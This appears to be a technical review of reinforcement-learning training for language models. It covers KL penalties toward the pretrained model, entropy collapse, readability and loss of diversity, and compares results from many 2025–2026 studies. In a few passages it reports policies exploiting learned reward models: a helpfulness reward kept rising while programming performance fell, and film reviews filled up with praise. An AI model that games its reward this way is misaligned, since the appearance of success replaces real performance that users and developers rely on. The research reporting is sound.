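Petrenko and colleagues also traced some entropy collapse to low numerical precision. Common training software rounds log-probabilities to bfloat16, a 16-bit format, before calculating the clipping ratio. For a token with a probability of 1%, the log-probabilities this format can represent are about 0.03 apart, so the ratio can be wrong by up to 3%.

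The researchers prove that these errors raise the ratio on average, so rewarded tokens hit the upper limit too early and penalized tokens hit the lower limit too late. This counteracts DAPO's change and pushes entropy down. According to their formula, however, the average bias is only about 0.008% for a token with a probability of 1%.

The experiment is more persuasive than the formula. With the default settings, the entropy of Qwen3-8B collapsed under DAPO on AppWorld. When the researchers stopped the rounding and trained in FP16, another 16-bit format with finer steps, entropy rose rapidly instead. The rounding had changed the clipping of fewer than 0.1% of tokens. Clipping may not explain the whole difference, because FP16 also reduced the mismatch between the text-generation software and the training software.

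They conclude that some of the entropy collapse in earlier studies may have come from numerical precision rather than the algorithms themselves. Precision can't explain all of the collapse, because the rounding had no measurable effect on RLOO, which still lost entropy in the 32-billion-parameter experiment.

### Entropy, accuracy and problems solved

Papers on these methods often treat higher entropy, higher accuracy and a wider range of correct answers as one benefit. On five math benchmarks, Jin and colleagues measured entropy, average accuracy and the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts.

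Their comparison includes two methods from Cui and colleagues, both aimed at likely tokens with high advantages. Clip-Cov cancels the updates for some of these tokens, and KL-Cov penalizes moving their probabilities away from what they were when the model generated the batch. Jin and colleagues' own method, reweighting, scales down the updates from rewarded tokens when entropy is low. The adjustable bonus increases its coefficient while entropy is below a chosen level and switches off above it.

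| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Entropy | Average accuracy | Solved in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO | 0.02 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| GRPO, upper limit 1.28 | 0.54 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Adjustable bonus, level 0.20 | 0.20 | 43.1% | 72.1% |
| Adjustable bonus, level 0.37 | 0.31 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.20 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.21 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| Reweighting | 0.19 | 45.7% | 73.2% |

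Every method kept far more entropy than GRPO, but none improved average accuracy by a full percentage point. All of them solved 0.9 to 4.6 percentage points more problems within 64 attempts. The amount of entropy doesn't explain these differences, because four methods ended with entropy near 0.2 but their results ranged from 72.1% to 75.8%.

The gains also didn't carry over to coding and instruction following, which weren't part of the training. On those tasks, the model solved 55.3% of problems within 64 attempts before training, 52.5% after GRPO, and 49.3% after GRPO with the higher clipping limit.

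A model can solve a problem at least once without finding several different solutions to it. Jin and colleagues found that models with higher entropy wrote more varied responses, but varied responses can include many kinds of wrong answer.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) likewise found that entropy didn't predict which methods did best. One method reduced entropy almost to zero early in training and still reached 71.0% on a standard math benchmark with a 7-billion-parameter model. Under Clip-Cov, the score of a model of the same size fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as its responses ran to the maximum length without giving an answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes a run without Clip-Cov in which entropy stayed up but accuracy fluctuated.

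The same method can also look much better in one study than in another. Compared with each study's baseline, Clip-Cov raised average accuracy by 6.2 points for Zhang and colleagues, left it unchanged for Jin and colleagues, and lowered it by 1.2 points for Jiang and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues' baseline already used the higher clipping limit, which may have left less to gain. Most of the experiments involve math problems answered in a single turn. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) warns that entropy is even less stable when models act over several turns.

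None of these reasoning experiments directly compares an entropy bonus with a KL penalty toward the pretrained model. The KL-Cov experiment comes closest. KL-Cov solved more problems than the adjustable bonus at the same entropy, but it compares the policy with its own recent version, so it doesn't restore the prior. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) propose a KL penalty that applies only to the distribution of correct responses. They report that it preserves variety among those responses and limits reward less than the usual penalty, but they don't test it against a bonus. The most direct comparison is still Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment experiment, where the bonus failed to keep the text fluent.

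## Why do reasoning models trained without the penalty still write readable text?

Since 2025, several teams have trained reasoning models with β at zero, and these models solve hard math problems in text that people can mostly follow. Their objective is the same pure reward maximization that led GPT-2 to write "Paris Paris Paris". They seem to stay readable mainly because training starts with a model that already writes well, reinforces only what that model itself produces, and stops long before the optimum. Checking answers automatically also gives the policy less to exploit than a learned reward does. But reasoning models can still mix languages, become harder to follow and lose variety.

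### Who drops the penalty, and why

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removes the penalty and briefly explains why. Training on human feedback is meant to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from the original, but a model that learns to write long solutions may have to move far, so the researchers consider the penalty unnecessary. Starting from Qwen2.5-32B, they raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from near zero to 50%, compared with 30% for their first attempt with ordinary GRPO. Removing the penalty isn't among the five changes they list as producing this gain, so the comparison doesn't show what its removal contributed.

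*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason for dropping the penalty. It describes the penalty as a way to keep the policy near text on which a learned reward model is accurate. A program that compares answers stays accurate however much the policy changes, so the penalty isn't needed for that purpose. Dropping it also saves the memory and computation that a second copy of the model needs. The paper's method, Dr. GRPO, raised the AIME score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 16.7% to 43.3%.

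*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) used plain PPO with no KL penalty and did better than DeepSeek's comparable 32-billion-parameter model in a tenth of the training steps. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, the project's tests suggested that the penalty kept responses from growing longer. In a Skywork-OR1 test that the survey also describes, the penalty pulled the policy back until its divergence was close to zero, and AIME accuracy stopped rising. But Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept the penalty and also reported large gains.

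Papers from 2026 still differed on whether to use the KL penalty. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO's objective, without a KL term, by default. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) found that adding the penalty made no noticeable difference to success rates during training. *RETOOLSQL* (Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) used a small penalty early in training and then reduced it to zero. Its model, based on Gemma 4 31B, turns questions into SQL database queries. In August 2026, the model ranked first among single models on the development set of BIRD, a standard benchmark for this task.

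These scores measure accuracy, not readability. The DAPO team found that very long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words. They attribute this to the way GRPO averages its loss within each response, which gives a token in a 10,000-token response a tenth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token one. Liu and colleagues point out that this averaging also discourages wrong answers less when they are long, so training favors long wrong answers. Both teams changed the averaging, which addressed part of the problem without bringing back the prior.

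### DeepSeek-R1-Zero had a weak penalty with a moving target

Many of these projects set out to reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but that its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The run had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, so the lack of a penalty can't explain these problems.

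That penalty was very weak. A divergence of 1,000 would have lowered the reward by one unit, as much as a correct answer added. For comparison, Ziegler and colleagues held the divergence near 10 in their sentiment experiment, although their texts were only 24 tokens long.

The penalty also soon stopped measuring distance from the pretrained model. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps of the 10,400-step run. The researchers explain that a policy may need to move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances this freedom against stability.

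A moving reference limits how fast the policy changes, but not how far it can eventually move from the prior. If training reached the optimum each time before the reference changed, each round would multiply every text's probability by another factor of exp(r(x)/β). After n rounds, the result would be the conditioned distribution with a coefficient of β/n. With 26 rounds, a coefficient of 0.001 would become about 0.00004.

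Such a penalty can still stabilize training when there is no pretrained knowledge to preserve. In one set of experiments, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained models from scratch on rewards that came only at the end of a task. Without the penalty (β = 0), GRPO's error grew during training. Penalizing divergence from the model that had just generated the samples prevented this.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero therefore doesn't cleanly test either condition. It mixed languages, so a weak penalty with a moving reference doesn't guarantee tidy text, but a fixed penalty toward the pretrained model might have had a different effect.

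### Stopping early acts like a penalty

In one idealized case, stopping early has exactly the same effect as a KL penalty. Because the natural gradient moves each text's logit in proportion to its advantage, the policy after training for a time t is

π_t(x) = π0(x) · exp(t · r(x)) / Z

This is the conditioned distribution with β = 1/t. The objective has no term for the pretrained model, but the pretrained model still affects the result because training starts from its weights. Its influence fades as training continues. In the earlier example with four texts, "great great great great" would have 0.09% of the probability at t = 10 and 92% at t = 100.

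Rare texts gain probability even more slowly at first under the ordinary policy gradient, because it multiplies each text's advantage by its probability. At the start of that example, it raises the logit of "The soup was great" about 1,600 times as fast as the garbled text's.

Real reasoning runs give a model little training in which to learn the one fixed text per prompt that the corner argument predicts. Liu and colleagues trained their model in 27 hours on eight GPUs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for much longer, but it went through its questions only 1.6 times, with 16 responses each time, or about 26 responses per question on average. Khalifa and colleagues' policies wrote without prompts, so every update acted on the same distribution, which may be one reason they broke down so early.

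### A policy can only reinforce what it writes

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on about 5.3 million responses, all written by the policy. A kind of gibberish that started with a probability of one in a trillion would almost certainly never have appeared among them unless earlier updates had made it more likely. By contrast, a pretrained model writes readable solutions from the start.

Liu and colleagues checked how much of the final behaviour existed before reward training. They gave 500 math questions to several pretrained models and found that all of them could already solve some. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, already wrote remarks such as "Wait, I'm overthinking." Qwen2.5 models answered best with no special prompt format, and the researchers suspect that their pretraining data included questions followed by their answers. If so, many of these recipes started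 from a pretrained model that had already learned something close to the desired style.

Kakkar and colleagues' results show the limits of learning this way. The researchers compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on worked solutions, including solutions to questions that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts.

| Training of Gemma 4 31B | Correct in one attempt | Correct at least once in 16 attempts |
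|---|---|---|
| None | 71.19% | 76.9% |
| Supervised | 72.69% | 81.29% |
| Reinforcement learning | 73.66% | 77.2% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 74.32% | 81.94% |

Reinforcement learning made correct queries more frequent but hardly increased the number of questions the model could solve at all. Supervised training did increase that number, because it supplied solutions the model hadn't written itself. The reinforcement learning runs used the small early penalty, which could also have kept the model close to the solutions it already wrote.

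This dependence on sampled successes exists even without a strong penalty. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) analyzes 910 training runs and estimates how many successful groups of samples a run needs. The researchers changed their recipe in 12 ways, and the slope of their fitted curve stayed the same in ten of them. A penalty toward the pretrained model with β = 1, far above the usual values for reasoning, made the curve steeper.

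A policy trained on its own samples can still change gradually. Each update changes what the policy writes next, so a slightly odd pattern can become common and lead to odder ones. We therefore need experiments to find out whether a policy stays near its starting point.

### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured this distance. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve math problems, answer chemistry questions and use software tools. They trained some models by GRPO with a yes-or-no reward and no KL penalty, and others by supervised training on example answers. They tried dozens of settings for each method and tested the trained models on unrelated benchmarks.

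Dymetman warns that an objective without the pretrained model risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses abilities it had before. Shenfeld and colleagues found very little forgetting after reinforcement learning. Scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed as accuracy on the new task rose, while models trained with supervision reached similar accuracy only by losing earlier abilities. The models trained on reward also stayed closer to the original model than the supervised ones did.

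The best predictor of how much a model forgot was its divergence from the pretrained model on the new task, measured as KL(π0‖π). This divergence averages over the pretrained model's texts, so it runs in the opposite direction from the usual penalty. A simple curve based on it explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment.

To find the cause, the researchers compared four training methods on the chemistry task. Two used samples from the policy and two used fixed data, and in each pair one method also learned from wrong answers. At the same accuracy, the two that sampled from the policy stayed closer to the original model than the two that used fixed data. Learning from wrong answers made little difference.

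They also offer a proof that policy-gradient training converges to the always-correct policy closest to its starting point. The proof assumes a yes-or-no reward and a convex set of possible policies, meaning one that contains every mixture of its members. It also assumes that training alternates between keeping the correct samples and fitting the policy to them. If real training worked like this, β = 0 would lead to the same distribution as a penalty shrunk toward zero, and correct answers would keep their original proportions.

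This conflicts with how the ordinary gradient behaves. In the earlier example, where two correct outputs start at 30% and 20%, the proof predicts a final split of 60% to 40%, but the ordinary gradient moves toward 100% for the first. GRPO takes small gradient steps and doesn't refit the policy to its correct samples, so it need not reach the closest solution. In the image-recognition experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the closest correct distribution and trained the network on it with supervised learning. The network forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning, which suggests that GRPO doesn't reach that solution.

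The conflict affects diversity more than readability. In the example, the 60–40 split has a divergence of 0.7 from the starting model, and always writing the first output has a divergence of 1.2. Always writing a correct text that had a starting probability of one in a trillion would have a divergence of 27.6. The policy gradient tends to settle on outputs that were likely from the beginning, so the model can lose variety while its text stays ordinary.

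The study is limited as evidence about the larger recipes. It used moderately sized models, left out methods that train on samples from older versions of the policy, and tested benchmark scores, not the readability of the reasoning. It also shows that reinforcement learning moves a model less than supervised training does, but the movement could still be large in long runs, as the DAPO and DeepSeek teams expect.

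### How much does clipping help?

In the discussion of Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian account, Jacob Hilton argued that a well-tuned PPO run doesn't need the KL penalty, because PPO's limits on each update already control how fast the policy changes. He expected this to work while training changes the policy only a little, but thought much heavier optimization might bring back the usual exploration problems.

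Petrenko and colleagues support the first part of this argument by showing that, with the common limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the entropy of a next-token distribution after an update stays between 80% and 120% of its previous value. This prevents a sudden collapse, but each update's bound is relative to the entropy just before it, so ten updates at the lower limit would leave only 11% of the original entropy.

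The limits also apply to each token separately. If every token in a 1,000-token response became 20% more likely, the response would become about e^182 times as likely. Few real updates come close to this, because most tokens in a typical response already have a high probability. Still, clipping can't keep a policy near the pretrained model over a long run, because it limits only how far the policy moves from its own recent version.

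Readable text does not depend on tight clipping either. In the first reinforcement stage for DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek set the clipping parameter to 10 instead of the usual 0.2. This let a token's probability grow elevenfold before the upper limit applied, and effectively removed the lower limit. DeepSeek reports that smaller values cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while larger ones could make training unstable.

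### What an automatic check rewards

DeepSeek's training supports the view that a learned reward is easier to exploit. The team avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. It needed a learned model of preferences to train DeepSeek-R1 to be helpful, but used it only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. In one documented run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

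Training with an automatic check also stops changing the policy once all its responses pass. In GRPO, a group of responses that all receive the same reward produces no update. If a policy solves a problem 99% of the time, about 85% of groups of 16 contain only correct answers. A learned reward model usually gives each response a slightly different score, so the policy keeps changing. This fits the result from Rita and colleagues, in which a policy trained without a penalty added more and more praise to its film reviews.

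The "Paris" experiment shows that a yes-or-no check isn't enough to keep text readable. Reasoning models probably differ because nonsense in the middle of a solution can lead to a wrong answer, whereas extra mentions of Paris couldn't lower the reward. A reasoning model uses its earlier text to work out what comes next, so the reward indirectly favours reasoning that the model can use.

Text can help a model reach the correct answer without being easy for a person to read. If two ways of writing a solution lead to the correct answer equally often, the check rewards them equally on average, even if one switches languages or leaves out steps. Reward training therefore puts no pressure on the model to preserve aspects of readability that don't affect the answer.

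### Mixed languages and reasoning that is harder to follow

Language mixing is the best-documented loss of this kind. DeepSeek suggests that R1-Zero mixed languages because its pretrained model had learned mostly from Chinese and English text. Such a model can continue a solution in either language, and the check on the final answer favours neither.

DeepSeek trained R1 with an added language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, consistency gradually worsened without this reward and stayed stable with it. Adding the reward left math performance about the same and slightly lowered coding performance. The gradual decline without it suggests that continued training on correctness made the model mix languages, and that the mixing wasn't just left over from the starting model.

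Before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek also trained the model on thousands of solutions that people and another model had rewritten in a more natural style and a single language. When DeepSeek later prepared more training data, it filtered out solutions with mixed languages or long paragraphs. Much of DeepSeek-R1's readability therefore comes from deliberate corrections, so it isn't evidence that reward training alone preserves readable text.

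Mathematical notation uses Latin letters even in Chinese text, so *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) ignores it and counts a switch only when the ordinary words change language. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) also finds that Chinese and English are the most common main languages in mixed reasoning. Performance on reasoning tasks tended to be better when the switching was more accurate and worse when it was more fluent. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that training for correct answers doesn't select for fluent text.

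Reasoning can become harder to follow even when it stays in one language. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) used another model to rate how easy reasoning was to understand. Training on correctness alone lowered the rating by 2.1 points, to the lowest of any method tested. Training for faithfulness, meaning that the answer depends on the written reasoning, raised it by 1.5 points. The paper's own method, which combines the two aims, scored 94.1, so the correctness-only model was still fairly readable. The comparison varied the reward, not the penalty, so the decline isn't necessarily due to a missing prior.

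Ratings like these can miss important gaps. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that researchers define legibility in different ways, and that a text can be clear sentence by sentence but skip steps that only a strong reader can fill in. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) uses a more practical test. It cuts off a solution before the answer and asks a model to predict where the reasoning leads. It tests other models and, separately, the model that wrote the solution, which distinguishes text that is generally readable from text that mainly helps its author.

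### A run that lost its variety within 40 steps

Kakkar and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of training with and without an early penalty. They trained a smaller model, Gemma 4 E4B, to write SQL queries. One run kept β at zero throughout. The other set β to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and zero after that. The reference was the frozen initial model, so this penalty pulled toward a fixed prior, unlike DeepSeek-R1-Zero's.

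Without the penalty, entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy then levelled off. The potential gain from taking several samples was largest at the earliest checkpoints. With the early penalty, entropy fell only to about 0.20, and accuracy kept improving past step 100. Final accuracy was 2.09 percentage points higher than without the penalty for single attempts, and 1.96 points higher with voting among 16 samples.

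This is one comparison on one task, and the gain is modest. The result concerns variety and continued learning, not fluency, because the reward included points for queries that ran and for following a required format. Both runs used DAPO's wider clipping limit, which didn't prevent the early fall in entropy.

The two runs began with the same weights, which preserved variety only briefly when the objective didn't maintain it. The corner argument describes the optimum of that objective, but the starting weights determine which texts the policy produces on the way there. Without a penalty, these weights can act as an implicit prior if training is short, and they may preserve fluency for much longer than variety.

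## Does keeping the prior prevent collapse?

With a KL penalty toward the pretrained model, the optimal policy can't put all its probability on one output, but it can put nearly all of it there. The penalty also can't restore variety that the pretrained model lacks, and training may reduce variety more than the objective requires. In one experiment on theorem proving, a strong penalty preserved variety but considerably reduced accuracy. Weaker penalties have failed to preserve variety in other settings.

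### The ratio between two outputs

Juneja and colleagues prove that the penalized optimum gives every output some probability if the pretrained model does, and conclude that the penalty prevents collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues show how little this guarantees. If we take the conditioned distribution's formula for two outputs, x and y, and divide one by the other, the constant Z cancels. The logarithm of the result is

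log(π\*(x)/π\*(y)) = log(π0(x)/π0(y)) + (r(x) − r(y))/β

The first term is the pretrained model's preference for x over y, and the second is the difference in reward divided by β. Suppose the pretrained model finds x and y equally likely, but x has 0.1 more reward. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy writes x 2.7 times as often as y. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, the ratio is e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43. The probability of y is still above zero, but nobody would see y in a sample. To keep the ratio below ten, β must be above 0.043.

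The researchers tested the formula on a simulated policy that chose among 100 tokens. One group of good tokens had a reward of 0.75 and a second group had 1.0, but the reference model gave each token in the first group about 6.7 times as much probability as each token in the second. Under the formula, the optimal policy switches from favoring the first group to favoring the second as β falls below 0.13, and the trained policies switched between 0.15 and 0.10. At β = 0.01, a token in the second group is about 10 billion times as likely as one in the first under the formula. A larger β keeps both groups but also gives more probability to bad tokens.

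### When the good outputs have equal rewards

With a pass-or-fail reward, all correct outputs get the same reward, so they keep the proportions they had in the pretrained model. A solution that the pretrained model rarely writes stays rare among the correct ones, however small β is.

Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. GX-Chen and colleagues want every high-reward output to have high probability, so they count a very uneven distribution over correct answers as a failure. Kruszewski and colleagues agree on the mathematics but consider the same distribution ideal, because it removes wrong answers and keeps everything else the pretrained model could do.

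An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues shows a more severe loss than the formula predicts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random, using KL penalties of various strengths and a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. The original model picked 1 more often than 2. After training, the model gave only one answer in all but one of the runs, and in most of these that answer was 1.

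The optimum would have kept the original odds between the two numbers, so the objective can't explain a run that always answers 2. These runs look more like the result of the policy gradient and random sampling causing drift among tied outputs. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* says the penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning.

### Raising the reward of good but unlikely outputs

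GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward so that all good outputs become equally probable at the optimum. They call the method mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). For each batch of samples, the program does the following:

1. Select the outputs whose reward reaches a chosen threshold.
2. Among these, find the output z that the pretrained model considers most likely. This is the anchor.
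3. Replace the reward of each selected output y with r(z) + β · (log π0(z) − log π0(y)), and leave all other rewards unchanged.

Suppose the pretrained model is 15 times as likely to produce the anchor as another good output, and β is 0.01. The other output then gets 0.01 × log 15, or about 0.027, more reward than the anchor. This exactly cancels the 15-fold difference in the ratio formula.

The method therefore removes the prior's influence, including its preference for fluent text, among outputs that reach the threshold. In the earlier four-sentence example, a threshold of 0.8 would give "great great great great" a third of the probability. The method needs a reward that scores garbled text below the threshold, although in practice training can only reinforce garbled text that the policy writes.

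On the task with two numbers, many MARA runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often and still learned the format. The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B, a chat model, on user requests with a learned reward. They ran MARA by changing the rewards in RLOO. They then sampled ten answers to each creative prompt in a set and scored the answers with a different reward model.

| Training | Reward | N-gram diversity | Semantic diversity | Distinct kinds of answer |
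|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA gave the highest rewards and the most kinds of answer, but the standard errors are about 0.1 for reward and 0.25 for kinds of answer, so some of these differences could be due to chance. MARA didn't recover the original model's semantic diversity.

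The third test used a model that writes molecules as strings, with a reward that combined predicted binding to a protein, resemblance to drugs and ease of synthesis. Each run could evaluate 10,000 molecules. With the main settings, MARA increased the number of different molecules scoring at least 0.80 from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on a harder one. The results were uneven across other settings. MARA found more high-scoring molecules than the standard method in 9 of 12 comparisons, often by less than the variation between runs. Two measures of how much the molecules' structures differed showed no consistent improvement, so MARA did not clearly explore more kinds of molecule.

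### Why reversing the penalty isn't enough

The forward divergence, KL(π0‖π), swaps the two distributions in the usual penalty. It becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any text the pretrained model could write. Researchers often call it "mass covering", which suggests it might prevent collapse.

That description applies when one fits a limited model to a fixed target. A narrow bell curve fitted to a target with two peaks will cover one peak if we minimize the usual divergence, and will spread across both if we minimize the forward divergence. A model flexible enough to match the target reaches it either way. Using the forward divergence as a penalty on reward training does something different, because it changes the target itself. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the new optimum:

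π(x) = β · π0(x) / (Λ − r(x))

Here Λ is a number slightly above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. As β shrinks, Λ approaches the highest reward, so the denominator for the best output becomes tiny and that output gets nearly all the probability.

If two outputs are equally likely under the pretrained model and have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the forward penalty at β = 0.001 gives the better one 99.5% of the probability. That is far less extreme than the factor of 10^43 under the usual penalty, but the policy would still write the other output only once in 200 attempts. When outputs have equal rewards, their denominators are also equal, so the policy keeps the pretrained model's relative probabilities for them, as before.

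The researchers also prove that, except in trivial cases, the gradient of this objective isn't the gradient of a forward divergence toward any fixed target. Distribution matching does minimize a forward divergence, which means imitating samples drawn from the target.

### Is the target at fault, or the way training approaches it?

Kruszewski and colleagues argue that the filtered pretrained model is a good target. In their account, diversity disappears because the network can't match that target exactly and reward training minimizes the wrong divergence between the two.

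Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, three of them valid. The target distribution gives the valid outputs probabilities of 20%, 44% and 36%. Suppose the network can represent only two policies. The first keeps these proportions but writes an invalid output 7% of the time. The second writes an invalid output only 2% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single valid one. The first is much closer to the target. Their divergences from the original model are about 0.44 and 1.22, so the penalized objective ranks the second policy higher whenever β is below 0.05/0.78, or about 0.064. Lowering β to raise the share of valid outputs can therefore select a policy with much less variety.

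Developers can't avoid this by training the policy to minimize the usual divergence from the filtered model, because that divergence is infinite for any policy that gives an invalid output any probability, as every standard language model does. Training can instead minimize the forward divergence, from the filtered model to the policy, which is finite.

Kruszewski and colleagues use a family of divergences with a setting α that runs from the forward divergence at 0 to the usual one near 1. Their method samples outputs from the policy and reinforces each correct one in proportion to the ratio of the target's probability to the policy's, raised to the power 1 − α. If the policy writes a correct proof a tenth as often as the target does, that proof counts 10 times as much at α = 0 as one the policy writes at the target's rate. It counts 5.6 times as much at α = 0.25 and 1.002 times as much at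 α = 0.999. Near 1, the method weights all correct proofs almost equally, much as plain REINFORCE does.

They tested it on a 7-billion-parameter model that supervised training had already taught to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. They trained the model on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others, so one problem is half a percentage point in the last column.

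| Training | Success in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| Matching, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| Matching, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| Matching, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| Matching, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

A KL penalty of 0.1 prevented the loss here, but it also removed nearly two thirds of the gain in single-attempt success. Without the penalty, the model trained with GRPO wrote 16 identical proofs for one problem that the researchers examined. The entropy of the lemmas and theorems used in its proofs fell from 4.1 to 2.6. Matching with a low α did slightly better than the penalty in both columns, by two or three problems in the second. Another method, similar in principle to MARA, lowers the reward for correct proofs that the policy is already likely to write. It reached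 67.7% and 86.0%.

The target doesn't require this trade-off. At β = 0.1, the conditioned distribution would solve a training problem 96% of the time even if the original model solved it only once in 1,000 attempts, while keeping the original model's variety of correct proofs. The penalized model's low success rate must come from something else, such as too little training, a network that can't represent the target, or difficulty applying what it learned to new problems. Kruszewski and colleagues say they can't yet tell whether different divergences help by changing the best policy the network can represent or by changing the course of training. They suggest testing this by starting α low and raising it during training.

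These results support their argument when rewards are pass-or-fail and the original model already wrote varied proofs for the task. The results don't contradict GX-Chen and colleagues about learned rewards, which give nearly every output a different score. With such rewards and a small β, the target itself is concentrated on a few outputs, so a model that matched it perfectly would still lose most of its variety.

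### Which stage of training removes the variety?

GX-Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues as evidence that reward training improves quality but reduces diversity. They also list ten later studies that observed a loss of diversity in areas including creative writing, random choices and reasoning. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call it a central paradox of reasoning RL that models often get better at solving problems in one attempt but solve fewer problems when given many attempts.

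Developers usually apply supervised training before reward training, so comparing a finished chat model with its pretrained version can't show which stage caused the loss of variety. If the penalty measures distance from the supervised model, and that model has already lost variety, the penalty preserves the loss.

The ratio formula separates the effects of supervised training and reward training on the target distribution. Suppose the raw model finds two answers equally likely, supervised training makes the first three times as likely, and 60% of people prefer the first. A reward model trained on those preferences scores the first answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces the first answer 173 times as often as the second, with a factor of 3 from supervised training and about 58 from reward training. At β = 1, reward training contributes a factor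 of only 1.5, and the total is 4.5. The preference data determine which answer gains from reward training, and a smaller β makes that gain larger.

There is no general figure for how much variety real models lose, but both experiments with tables above isolate the effect of the reward stage, because they measured the change from a model that had already gone through supervised training. In the Lean experiment, reward training without a penalty lowered the share of problems solved in 256 attempts by 5.5 percentage points, while training with a strong penalty did not lower it. On the creative prompts, the effect depended on the measure. Ordinary reward training lowered semantic diversity by about 12%, hardly changed the number of distinct kinds of answer, and raised n-gram diversity by 20% or more. Neither experiment shows how much variety supervised training had already removed.

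### When the reward is for being certain

A penalty can also fail when the reward directly favours low entropy. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, studied rewarding a model for confidence in its own output, on the theory that confident answers are more often right. Such rewards require no test cases or correct answers. They tried four measures of confidence on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, using 6,753 programming problems.

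Without a penalty, all four rewards led to collapse. The average response shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to around 1,000 or fewer at step 100, and the model repeated itself more and used fewer words associated with reasoning. GRPO with real test cases, also without a penalty, kept responses at about 5,300 tokens and preserved most of the original entropy.

The researchers then added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005. It slowed the fall in entropy but didn't prevent collapse, and its effect on final accuracy varied:

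| Confidence reward | Final accuracy, no penalty | Final accuracy, β = 0.005 | Final response length, β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from a uniform distribution | 9.3% | 13.0% | 1,460 tokens |
| Low entropy of each next-token distribution | 13.9% | 12.7% | 1,038 tokens |
| High probability of the tokens written | 13.9% | 14.2% | 1,170 tokens |
| Lead of the top token over the second | 13.3% | 14.1% | 1,170 tokens |

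The first row exaggerates the benefit because the penalized run ended at step 80 and the other at step 200. In the other three rows, the runs without a penalty ended with responses almost at the 8,192-token limit and entropy near zero. The penalty prevented this, but responses still became much shorter than they were at the start. The researchers saw the same delay with a 7-billion-parameter coding model, again without a substantial gain in final accuracy.

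The third reward shows why a small penalty can't solve the problem. That reward is the average log-probability that the policy gives to the tokens it writes. If the program also averages the penalty over tokens, the combined objective is

(1 − β) · (average of log π) + β · (average of log π0)

For any β below 1, the optimum is a single text, even with the prior in the objective. A policy that always writes the same text brings the first term to its maximum, zero. The second term is highest when that text is the one with the greatest average log-probability under the pretrained model. The usual conditioned distribution doesn't apply, because this reward changes as the policy changes. At β = 0.005, the pressure toward certainty is about 200 times as strong as the entropy part of the penalty.

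### Huge rewards at almost no cost

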